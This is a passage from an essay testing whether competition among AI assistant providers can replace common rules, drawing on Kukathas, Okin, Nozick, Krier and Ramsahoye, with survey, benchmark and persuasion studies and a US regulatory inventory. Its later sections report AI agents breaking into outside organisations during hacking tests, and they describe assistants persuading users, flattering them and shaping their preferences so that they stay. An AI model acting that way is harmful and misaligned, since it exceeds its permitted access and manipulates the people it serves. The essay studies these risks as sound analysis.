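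Kukathas's position has exceptions. Elsewhere he says that members always have the right to leave, which does not fit a Federation in which some communities hold people against their will. The right protects nobody in a community that ignores it unless someone enforces it. Enforcing it would mean deciding which obstacles to leaving are unacceptable, and Kukathas's own five steps would then lead from that one standard to a central court. He also says that groups must respect the ban on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", but Green (1998) argues in *Rights of Exit* that nothing in the rest of the theory would justify it. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), Kukathas sympathises with some forms of anarchism but does not rule out every role for the state. So he may leave a small role for a central authority.

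### Members who are too weak to leave

A theory that relies so heavily on leaving has a serious problem if the people who most need to leave cannot. The feminist philosopher Susan Okin raised this objection to Kukathas, and Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, presents her case fully before answering it.

Okin points out that when an outside government leaves a group alone, it leaves the group's leaders in charge, and they are often men. She also doubts that members' acceptance proves much. A girl who has learned since birth that she is inferior may accept her place, but this shows the group's power over her without showing that the group is entitled to it.

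Okin's last objection concerns a case that Kukathas had used himself. He thought British courts were right to annul forced marriages when a bride appealed to them, since the wider society has no duty to enforce an immigrant community's customs. Okin replied that parents would take this to mean they may coerce a daughter as long as they can get away with it, and that families can make it extremely hard for her to go to court. She returned to the subject in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), whose subtitle includes the words "realistic rights of exit".

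Discussing the familiar advice to "love it or leave it", Green agrees with Kukathas that people may freely take substantial risks. But he asks whether leaving a church or an ethnic group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members of these groups need no rights except the right to leave. Hardly anyone would accept a government that abolished free speech and told its citizens that they could always emigrate. He also cites a Canadian case in which two Hutterites, members of a Christian group that holds its property in common, sued for a share of their colony's assets after it expelled them. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them in order to respect the colony's religious autonomy.

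In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry, a political philosopher and critic of multiculturalism, tried to sort the losses people face when they leave a group. A woman who leaves her church may lose the comfort of its rituals, which no state could give back. Her old friends may avoid her, as they are entitled to do. But if a fellow believer who employs her sacks her for leaving, the state can reasonably step in. This is a sensible way to protect the freedom to leave without requiring every church to become liberal. It also needs a judge to decide which kind of loss each one is, and the Hutterites' lost property could be argued either way.

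Others have also criticized reliance on exit. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) credits Green with an influential critique of the "market-model" idea of exit, and says this idea overlooks burdens such as the loss of family and friends. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but conclude that freedom of exit does not protect it well enough. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, observes that theorists who disagree about much else also treat exit as the main safeguard. The objection therefore applies to many theorists besides Kukathas.

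Kukathas accepts that the inequalities of power Okin describes exist, and when asked whether his theory tolerates them, he answers "inescapably yes". He disagrees with her about the remedy. He thinks that if elites can capture power in their own small groups, they are also better placed than weaker members to capture it higher up. Even when different people hold power at the centre, they will often have more in common with other elites than with the women they are meant to protect.

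On acquiescence, he replies that a state which dismisses a woman's stated wishes as inauthentic silences her again. He argues that acquiescence is a reason for caution before outsiders overturn a practice, though he doesn't claim it amounts to real consent. His example is Australia, where mostly well-intentioned officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. The policy began to end only in the 1970s.

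The Australian case is a serious warning against letting a central authority remake a community, but it is much weaker evidence against one that protects people's ability to leave. The courts that annul forced marriages are also part of a central power, and Kukathas approves of what they do. In *The Case for Place-Based Liberalism*, Quigley wants American towns to have far more control over their own affairs but still thinks the system needs a strong central government. The federal government would redistribute wealth and pay benefits that people could keep when they moved, because towns will govern well only if residents can afford to leave.

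People seldom lose their family by leaving an AI provider, so much of Okin's and Green's objection does not apply to an adult who picks an assistant for personal use. It applies more strongly when someone else made the choice, as with a child whose parents signed up to Birch. Kukathas's warning about capture applies to any body that sets common rules for providers, regardless of how hard it is to leave a provider.

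### Bargaining agents and the law around them

The version written for AI would have people settle their conflicts directly, to avoid the captured regulator. Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, published it in 2025 as *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute written in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could agree on a price for the pollution, and nobody would need to regulate it. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the result, so governments step in with blunt rules. Krier thinks AI could remove most of this expense.

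Krier imagines that everyone has a personal agent, a program that knows its owner's preferences and negotiates for them. A family has a child with asthma, so their agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. The delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to get to hospital, all the agents drop their prices at once. For questions that payment shouldn't decide, such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would let the agents vote, with equal weight for each person.

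Some residents will demand absurd sums to block a project. Krier suggests that homeowners join a bargaining club in which each privately states a minimum price. Software turns these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payout for everyone, so exaggerating gains nothing and may prevent the deal. For those who still exaggerate, he proposes a tax on the value they claim for their property. The club can be voluntary, but the tax has to be compulsory, and some authority has to levy it.

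Krier concedes that bargaining cannot start until everyone knows who has which right, and the outcome can depend on who has it. Suppose a delivery firm gains 40 a day by driving through a street. A poor family there would want 60 a day to put up with the fumes, but has only 20 to spare. If the firm has the right to drive there, it will keep driving because the family can't pay it enough to stop, whereas if the family has the right to refuse, the firm will stop because the family would want more than the firm gains.

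- If the family has a right to clean air, the firm must pay 60 for something worth 40 to it, so the trucks stay away.
- If the firm has a right to use the street, the family must pay at least 40 to keep the trucks out. It has only 20, so the trucks come.

Bargaining is free in both cases, but the air the child breathes differs. A richer family could have paid the 40 a day. The trucks would then have stayed away under either rule, but the family would have been 40 a day poorer under the second. Krier himself mentions a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs cash. Krier also notes that people tend to ask more for giving up a right than they would pay to get it.

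He calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He prefers to start with the rights that courts have worked out over centuries and to change them through democratic politics. In the AI market, someone has to decide whether a job applicant starts with the right to have a person read her CV or the employer starts with the right to use software. Agents could negotiate exceptions afterwards, but competition among their makers would not settle who starts with the right.

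Krier then asks whom an agent should obey, and answers with three nested layers. The outermost is the law, which forbids any agent to help its owner commit fraud or hire a killer. The next layer consists of competing providers, which he treats as voluntary associations with their own rules. A provider may refuse subjects that it thinks would damage its brand or its community, and a customer who finds this too restrictive can go to a competitor. At the centre is the user, who should have immense freedom to tune the agent to her own values. Krier expects competition to be the main thing that keeps agents loyal, because he thinks switching providers will be almost effortless.

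Alder and Birch would both fit in the middle layer. Cedar would aim for the outer one, and nothing in Krier's scheme stops it from getting there. If a legislature banned conversations about assisted dying, no provider or user could bargain around the law. Krier says that the state should become much leaner and do only what it alone can do, but unlike Nozick he gives no principle that would exclude such a ban. He relies on democratic institutions to draw the line, though he describes them as slow, captured and dysfunctional. He hopes agents will improve them, for instance by auditing officials automatically. He also acknowledges that bargaining cannot stop a ruler from breaking a promise, because no outside court can enforce it.

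Krier's other large concession is that bargaining cannot prevent every catastrophe. Someone who intends to release a pathogen is not looking for a deal, and no price would make an engineered pandemic acceptable. Krier says the state, as "framework guarantor", must "define the absolute boundaries" of what agents may do, protect people from violence and enforce the contracts that agents make. Kukathas's Federation would struggle here, because it allows outsiders to use force only in defence, and they would need to act before anyone released a pathogen.

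The central authority has still more to do in Krier's version, because he worries that poor people will have a worse agent or none. He suggests that governments or charities provide a basic agent, as some countries provide public defenders, or give people vouchers or computing credits to spend as they like. He recognizes that a government paying only for "essential" uses would have to decide what is essential, which is the sort of central planning he wants to avoid. His compromise is a general allowance for everybody plus targeted support for legal and democratic purposes. Whoever funded the targeted support would still decide which purposes qualify.

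### Keeping cultures apart without locking people in

Krier assumes that people's preferences are their own and that the agents only have to represent them, but advanced AI might change what people want. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, considers what would then happen to a world of many cultures. He takes three terms from a 2020 essay by the economist Robin Hanson, who divides the design of any utopia into its garden (relations among its members), its wall (how it deals with outsiders) and its world (its part in larger systems of coordination).

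Ramsahoye asks how well each community in such a world maintains its way of life from one generation to the next, which he calls cultural integrity, and how easily people and ideas move between communities, which he calls permeability. A good plural order needs plenty of both. If integrity is low and permeability is high, one culture can take over all the rest. If integrity is high and permeability is low, communities survive but their members are stuck inside them. If both are low, every culture decays and none can revive the others.

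One set of values could take over without anyone imposing it. An idea may prevail simply because it spreads more easily than its rivals, helped by propaganda that an AI system has fitted to each person's weaknesses. Everybody might come to agree on a single attractive vision, and people would lose all the other good lives they might have led. Or a state that wins the race for advanced AI might impose its culture by force. Ramsahoye also describes gradual nudging that its targets experience as their own free choice. If that happened, users' happiness with Alder would no longer show that it suited them. Nozick avoided this problem in his imagined worlds by forbidding their designers to create inhabitants who were bound to like living there.

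The obvious way for a community to resist a powerful culture is to block more outside influence. Governments already filter what their citizens can read, and Ramsahoye expects AI to make filtering far more thorough. He warns that in the extreme case a state could shape its members' values so completely that nobody would want to use their right to leave. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one subsection of the essay, describes a *Symmetry Problem*, in which measures that keep a powerful culture out also tend to keep members in, and measures that free members also let that culture in. A good balance exists only if communities can block hostile influence selectively, and Aggarwal says nobody yet knows whether they can.

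A regulator of AI providers could face a small version of the same problem. Suppose Birch's assistant refuses to describe rival assistants. A rule requiring it to describe them would help a dissatisfied customer find Alder. But if Alder were much larger, the rule would also give it a way into every religious household that had chosen Birch to keep Alder out. Either ruling would favour one view of what a community may protect.

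Ramsahoye responds by giving the centre a great deal of power. He wants the present system of sovereign states to become something like a democratic world federation. It would protect people's freedom to enter and leave communities, provide a way to found new ones, and restrain cultures that try to expand at others' expense. If defences against cultural influence proved too weak to restrain such cultures, he would exclude them from the arrangement, and he mentions "even elimination". He would prefer voluntary cooperation throughout, but he allows targeted, non-violent intervention against a regime that uses the principle of non-interference to trap its people. He also suggests a parliament of AI systems that would represent different cultures and look for compromises.

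He nevertheless says that his order needs only a minimal agreement on sovereignty and non-interference, and he hopes that even expansionist cultures will accept it as better than nothing. Cedar might accept it if it expected to lose a fight. But Cedar would be agreeing to much more than non-interference, because the federation could decide that Cedar's advertising was an attempted takeover.

Ramsahoye recommends the Internet Government, a project of The Society Library that he presents as a variation on Alexander's UniGov. It would represent perspectives instead of people. Citizens would upload arguments, the system would separate sound reasoning from fallacies, and a mathematical threshold would replace majority rule in finding laws that meet "all legitimate concerns". Ramsahoye says that the project still seems to be at an early concept stage. Even a finished version would leave the decisive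 choices to whoever decided which concerns were legitimate and where to set the threshold. Citizens would find it hard to vote these people out, since the system does not count votes in the ordinary way. His essay sketches scenarios without estimating their likelihood, so it is better evidence of what a plural order might need than of what will happen to one.

### What each version leaves at the centre

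| Task | Alexander, on Slate Star Codex | Kukathas, Federation of Liberty | Krier | Ramsahoye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop communities from attacking each other | Yes, with a common army | No; victims and their agents may defend themselves | Yes, through the state | Yes, and contain expansionist cultures |
| Protect people who want to leave | Yes, with free transport | No; others may shelter those who get out | Mostly left to competition among providers | Yes, by intervening if necessary |
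| Oversee children's upbringing | Yes, with strict laws and a compulsory class | No | No stated duty | No stated duty |
| Deal with harms that cross boundaries | Yes, by force if necessary | No final judge | Yes, by fixing the starting rights and enforcing bargains | Yes, through a federation and its representatives |
| Limit the spread of ideas | Yes, when a community asks | No | No | Yes, to prevent a takeover |
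| Pay for people's choices | Yes, with tickets and ships, and redistribution in one passage | No | Yes, with basic agents or credits for those who need them | Yes, at least by helping people to found communities |
| Forbid catastrophic acts in advance | Only as a harm to other communities | No | Yes, absolutely | No stated duty |

Kukathas comes nearest to the dissolution claim. His Federation has no body that sets standards for everyone, and his reason for leaving it out still holds when people disagree deeply. But to do without one, he accepts that some communities will hold their members captive, which few people who cite the variety of AI providers have said they would accept. He also keeps plenty of authority, because each island has its rulers. In an AI market the providers would take the rulers' place, so Alder would decide for Alder's users and Birch for Birch's. With nobody above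 the providers, an outsider whom Birch's system had treated badly could complain only to Birch.

In Krier's middle layer, providers set their own rules and customers who dislike them go elsewhere, which is almost the dissolution claim. But the passage describing it doesn't support that claim on its own, because in the outer layer the state allocates the initial rights and sets limits that no provider may cross.

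## Checking whether an AI market meets the conditions

If switching providers is harder than Krier expects, a user could keep an assistant whose values she dislikes. But easy switching alone does not support the dissolution claim. Someone must be able to offer an alternative, and the alternatives must differ on questions users care about. Providers must also leave bystanders alone and must not create the preferences they satisfy. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own check.

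### Can users leave?

In Nozick's model, people stay only where they prefer to be, but in a real market they may stay for other reasons. Bader lists four kinds of false stability, in which members stay even though they would be better off elsewhere by their own standards.

| What keeps people in place | How it could happen with AI assistants |
|---|---|
| Switching costs | A user prefers Alder's assistant, but moving her records there would take a weekend |
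| Failed coordination | Ten colleagues who share their work through Birch's assistant would all prefer Alder's, but nobody gains by moving alone |
| Mistaken beliefs | A user avoids a small provider because she wrongly expects it to close within a year |
| Weak will | A writer knows that he needs an assistant that criticises his drafts, but he keeps returning to one that praises them |

Switching costs are the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose a rival's assistant would be worth $5 a month more to a user than her present one, and she expects this to last 12 months. Switching would gain her 12 × $5 = $60, minus the cost of the move. If the move costs $90, she would lose $30, so she stays. If it costs $30, she would gain $30, so she leaves. She prefers the rival by the same amount in both cases, but someone who looked only at customer numbers would conclude that she was satisfied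 if she stayed.

A provider can exploit a user's cost of moving to a rival. If moving costs her $90 and she expects the rival's advantage to last a year, her provider can be worse by up to $7.50 a month before she leaves. With a moving cost of $30, it can be worse by only $2.50 a month. If assistants change so quickly that she can count on a rival's $5-a-month advantage for only four months, that advantage is worth $20, and she stays even when moving costs $30.

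How hard it is to leave an assistant depends partly on what it has learned about its user. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes how AI companies are building tools that remember users' conversations and search histories. OpenAI advertises that "the more you use it, the more useful it becomes", so a user also has more to lose by leaving. Competitors have an interest in reducing that loss. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground*, Google has introduced tools that let people import their memories and conversations from other chatbots into Gemini.

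The best evidence that users can switch between assistants comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which surveyed users of AI assistants in late 2025. Among the 170 people who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 52.9% had used at least three. Awan, Munaf and Noor take this as a sign that switching costs are negligible. However, they recruited people mainly through online technology groups, and almost 80% of respondents used AI daily. They probably find switching easier than most people do.

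Trying a second assistant also doesn't mean leaving the first. In the same survey, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had switched to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute the gap to habit and the tendency to stick with a default, though people who have already left one assistant may be harder to please.

The public seems to try fewer assistants. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 6% use Claude. The shares for all seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116%, so the average adult, counting those who use none, uses just over one.

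Some people do leave, perhaps for reasons that matter to the dissolution claim. *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* (Andrews, 2026) argues that people who moved early in the year cared more about governance and the ability to take their data with them than about the product's interface. This is trade press commentary, and it does not report how many of those who remained wanted to leave. *The Cost of Switching* (Lynch Insights, 2025) describes one writer's attempt to leave ChatGPT and their return because the drawbacks of moving outweighed the benefits. This is only one person's experience, but customer numbers do not reveal cases like it.

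The clearest way to find out which customers are stuck would be to make switching easy and see who leaves. Google's import tools are a rough version of this experiment. If a provider lost many customers soon after a rival made importing easy, those customers had probably wanted to leave already. If few left, the provider might suit them, but the other three kinds of false stability could still be keeping them there. For example, a writer might stay because they enjoy the AI's praise, which an import tool wouldn't change.

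### Can anyone start a new provider?

Leaving does little to help someone who dislikes every available assistant. In Nozick's model she can imagine a new world, but in a real market someone has to build her a new assistant. Few groups could afford to train a leading model from scratch, but others can start from an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training so that other people can run it on their own computers and train it further. A patients' association could train such a model to talk differently about assisted dying.

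Defenders of the market can point out that open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. They compared models on an index that combines results from many tests. For each day, they counted back to the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

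"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

The average difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

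This is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant with different values. A model four or even six months behind the best can hold a sensible conversation about assisted dying, and people who want that conversation may not care that another model is better at mathematics. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the commercial analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could also do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

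But the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. On one test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months. The overall gap was a little smaller before, averaging three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

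Even a short lag could matter in the world Krier describes, where agents negotiate with each other. A family with an older model might get a worse deal from a delivery company with a newer one. The family would then have to choose between an agent that shares their values and one that bargains well.

New providers would also depend on the companies that publish open models, because a patients' association cannot retrain the next generation of a model if its developer keeps it private. Entry would clearly have failed if developers did that, or if the lag grew to years. It would also have failed, less obviously, if fifty assistants with different names all ran on the same three models with their defaults unchanged, because the new providers would not have given users any more choice of values.

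### Do providers differ on what divides their users?

A user can escape a provider's values only if some other provider has different ones. The best-known evidence that AI systems are alike is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers selected 100 open-ended requests based on people's real requests to a chatbot, such as a motto for a social media page or a short description of a phone case. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model they tested, and report 25 models in detail.

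To compare the answers, Jiang and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a score close to 1 for nearly identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

- In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.
- Answers from different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models.
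- Randomly paired answers from the whole collection, which mostly answered different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.
- For each request there were 25 × 50 = 1,250 answers. On average, the 50 most alike came from about eight different models. If every model had a distinctive style, all 50 would have come from one.

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

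A re-examination by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, makes these figures look less dramatic. They object to the comparison with random pairs, because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, only slightly below the lowest average similarity between models. Between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence.

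Some of the effect remains. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river metaphor in 80.5% of 750 answers from newer models. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

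Some of the sameness also depends on how people ask. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers spread out considerably on their measures, but the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. So users can get more variety by asking for it, but a user who types a plain request will probably get a similar answer from whichever provider she chooses.

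Neither study measured agreement about values. One assistant might write that dying patients should be free to choose when to die, and another that they should not. These sentences share nearly all their words and would probably get a high similarity score, although Alder would endorse the first and Cedar the second. A curt refusal and a long, gentle one might get a low score, although both leave the patient without an answer.

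In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 ratings of answers. Each example was judged by 25 people, who often disagreed about which of two answers was better. The programs that companies use to score answers in training matched human judgement less well where people disagreed or liked several answers equally. Jiang and colleagues think this leads training to favour one answer over others that people find just as good. Providers that used similar scoring programs might come to share values in this way, but the study did not test this.

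There is some evidence that providers' content policies differ enough to affect which assistant people choose. Awan and colleagues found that users chose xAI's Grok for its content policy, while Claude's users cited the quality of its answers. But content filtering was also one of the two most common complaints across all the assistants, which suggests that some users had not found a policy they liked from any provider.

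A better check would ask every provider's assistant, on its default settings, questions that users disagree about, and record which answers each group of users would accept. Uniform answers would be a failure only in cases such as when many users of every provider object to the same refusal and no provider changes it. For those users, the effect would be the same as if a law required the refusal.

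### Does a provider affect only its own customers?

Real associations, unlike Nozick's imagined worlds, can affect one another, as Bader emphasises, and an outsider has no subscription to cancel.

The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July during a test of their hacking ability. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. None of the four organisations was harmed through its own use of an AI assistant, so using a different one would not have protected them.

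Customers could act on behalf of outsiders. If people choose assistants partly for their governance, as Andrews claims, some will leave a provider whose agents break into other companies, which gives the provider a commercial reason to be careful. This can constrain providers, but only if customers hear about the harm and care enough to leave. Pressure from customers is weakest when they benefit, as an employer may from software that rejects applicants quickly but unfairly. Courts may award such outsiders compensation, but a court's power over providers does not come from competition.

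To find a failure of this kind, one would have to ask people who are not customers, because it would not appear in customer surveys. Customers could stay satisfied and keep their providers while other companies paid to repair their systems or applicants missed out on jobs without ever learning why.

### Where do users' preferences come from?

Suppose Cedar's assistant declines to discuss assisted dying, and 40 of its 100 customers would rather have an assistant that discusses it. Cedar then fails Nozick's test. It could pass by changing its assistant, or by having the assistant spend a year persuading the 40 that nobody should discuss assisted dying with a machine. If the persuasion worked, all 100 would want to stay, and Cedar would pass without having changed its policy.

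Bader explains why the test cannot rule this out. Nozick defines a utopian association by what its members want now, regardless of how they came to want it. People brainwashed into contentment therefore count as living in a utopia. They might well prefer never to have been brainwashed, but that is a preference about their past, and the association passes as long as they would not rather belong to a different one.

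According to Bader, Nozick's argument does not rule out forcing people into an association if they are glad to be there afterwards. It does not even rule out killing the dissatisfied, because its test covers only members who exist. Nozick needs his separate theory of rights to forbid either.

For the argument to work, users must form their preferences without the provider steering them towards its own product. Nobody has shown that a provider does this deliberately, but there is now good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated it again. The persuader was either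 a human or one of several leading AI models, which the researchers had told to persuade by giving information. Participants did not know which they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | How many | Shift towards the proposal, against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
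| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then did slightly better, though the improvement could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

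Speed and volume seem to explain the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable factual claims in a conversation changed more minds, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information, which casts doubt on the idea that users will notice a misleading assistant and leave it.

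In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants in the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

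A single conversation is therefore unlikely to remake anyone's values. But someone who uses an assistant daily may have hundreds of conversations a year, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Nor did they test whether an assistant can make people content with the assistant itself, as Cedar would need to do. The experiments show that assistants can persuade people when instructed to, but leave open how much ordinary chatbots influence their users.

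Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that build these systems could gain influence even if everyone had equal access, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for. Campaigns for and against assisted dying might both subscribe to Birch and find that its assistant argues well for only one of them. The voters who received the messages would be outsiders.

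It would be hard to detect that a provider was shaping its users' preferences, because the users would say they were happy and turn down offers from rivals. A researcher could test for this by randomly assigning people to different assistants for a year and comparing how their opinions changed. If each group drifted towards its own assistant's defaults, its satisfaction at the end would be weak evidence that the assistant had suited the preferences its members started with.

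### Which failures competition could cure

Competition is good at supplying missing options. If many people want an assistant that discusses assisted dying frankly and no provider offers one, a newcomer can make money by doing so, and open models lower its startup costs. Competition doesn't help when too few people want an option to cover its cost. It can also correct some mistaken beliefs. For example, if customers wrongly fear that a small provider is about to close, the provider has good reason to publish its accounts.

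Competition can make switching providers easier or harder. Google gains by making it easy to import memories from ChatGPT, but every provider, including Google, also gains by remembering so much that its own customers hesitate to leave. Which effect is stronger may vary between providers and from year to year. If the second is stronger, a law requiring portable records would help more than another provider would.

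More providers would do little for the ten colleagues who share their work through Birch, because they need to agree on a time and a destination, and a longer list of destinations might make that harder. More providers also wouldn't necessarily help the writer who prefers praise. Someone might sell him a stern assistant that he cannot switch off, but others would compete to flatter him, and he has already chosen flattery on a bad day.

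The failures that involve outsiders and manufactured preferences are worse, because competition can reward them. A provider that pays to keep its agents out of other people's systems has higher costs than one that does not, and its customers may notice only the price. A provider that can make its users want what it sells will keep them without improving anything. A rival could try to persuade them back, but the outcome would then depend on which company had the more persuasive system. To stop either practice, someone must be able to restrain a provider whose own customers have no complaint.

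## Finding the statutes and licences that bind every provider

A statute or licence binds a provider whether or not its customers complain. But a law can bind every AI company in a country and still leave them free to choose their systems' values. Some laws require only paperwork, while others prohibit assistants from saying certain things. Telling them apart takes an inventory of each market's rules.

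### The inventory in four steps

1. List the statutes, regulations and licences that apply to every provider in the market, and separate those in force from proposals.
2. Name the author of each one, meaning whoever has the power to change it.
3. Find out whether it is a floor or a ceiling by asking what happens to a lower authority that wants to demand more.
4. Estimate its value content by counting the providers whose conduct it changes on a question that divides users.

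The fourth step is the hardest. Alder's assistant discusses assisted dying frankly, while Birch's and Cedar's decline. The count for four possible laws would be as follows.

| Law | Who would have to behave differently | Count |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant may explain how to make nerve gas | Nobody | 0 of 3 |
| No assistant may discuss assisted dying | Alder | 1 of 3 |
| Every assistant must discuss assisted dying frankly with adults who ask | Birch and Cedar | 2 of 3 |
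| Every provider must file a yearly safety report | All three, but no user disputes the change | 0 of 3 |

The count gives every provider equal weight, so it understates the effect of the second law if Alder has most of the users. It also leaves out providers that never start, such as a patients' association that gives up its plan for a franker assistant because of the law.

Nobody can observe directly what a provider would have done without a law. The best substitutes are what it did before the law, what it does in countries without one, and what it does after a repeal. All of these can mislead because a company may keep one version of its product worldwide to save money.

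### Why floor or ceiling matters to the states

Suppose Congress required every AI company to undergo a safety audit every two years, while California wanted one every year and Texas wanted none.

| | If the federal law is a floor | If the federal law is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Audits under California law | Every year | Every two years |
| Audits under Texas law | Every two years | Every two years |

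A floor lets states differ in only one direction. California can require more than Texas does, but Texas can't have the weaker rules it wants. A ceiling stops both states from adding requirements, and Texas still can't have weaker rules.

Congress can limit state AI rules without setting federal requirements of its own. In 2025 some members wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have left many questions without any rule. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

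A floor may allow less variety than the table suggests. If a company finds it cheaper to run one audit schedule for the whole country, it will follow California's everywhere, and Texans will live under a rule made by a legislature they do not elect. States can also contradict each other. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of online safety laws at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some of these laws require companies to check users' ages, and some restrict the personal information needed for the check. He thinks such conflicts burden small firms most and may lead some to withdraw from difficult states.

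CCIA's chief economist also estimated that one national rulebook, achieved through preemption, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence that the gain would be that large, or that there would be any gain.

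On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy". His argument resembles Nozick's case for the filter, since fifty legislatures can try out rules and drop the bad ones. The comparison is imperfect because someone who dislikes Utah's AI law has to leave the state to avoid it.

### The United States: an order to officials

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. It has a presidential order, a regulator's proposal, many state laws and a bill. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law.

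| Instrument | Author | Status | Effect on stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | President Trump | In force since December 2025 | Officials must challenge them |
| Policy statement on accuracy | Federal Trade Commission | Proposed in July 2026 | The Commission would treat some as preempted |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Colorado legislature | Signed, due to apply from 1 January 2027 | None, being a state law itself |
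| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Congress, if it passes the bill | Not passed, with a rewrite under way | A ceiling in the July text, a floor in the planned rewrite |

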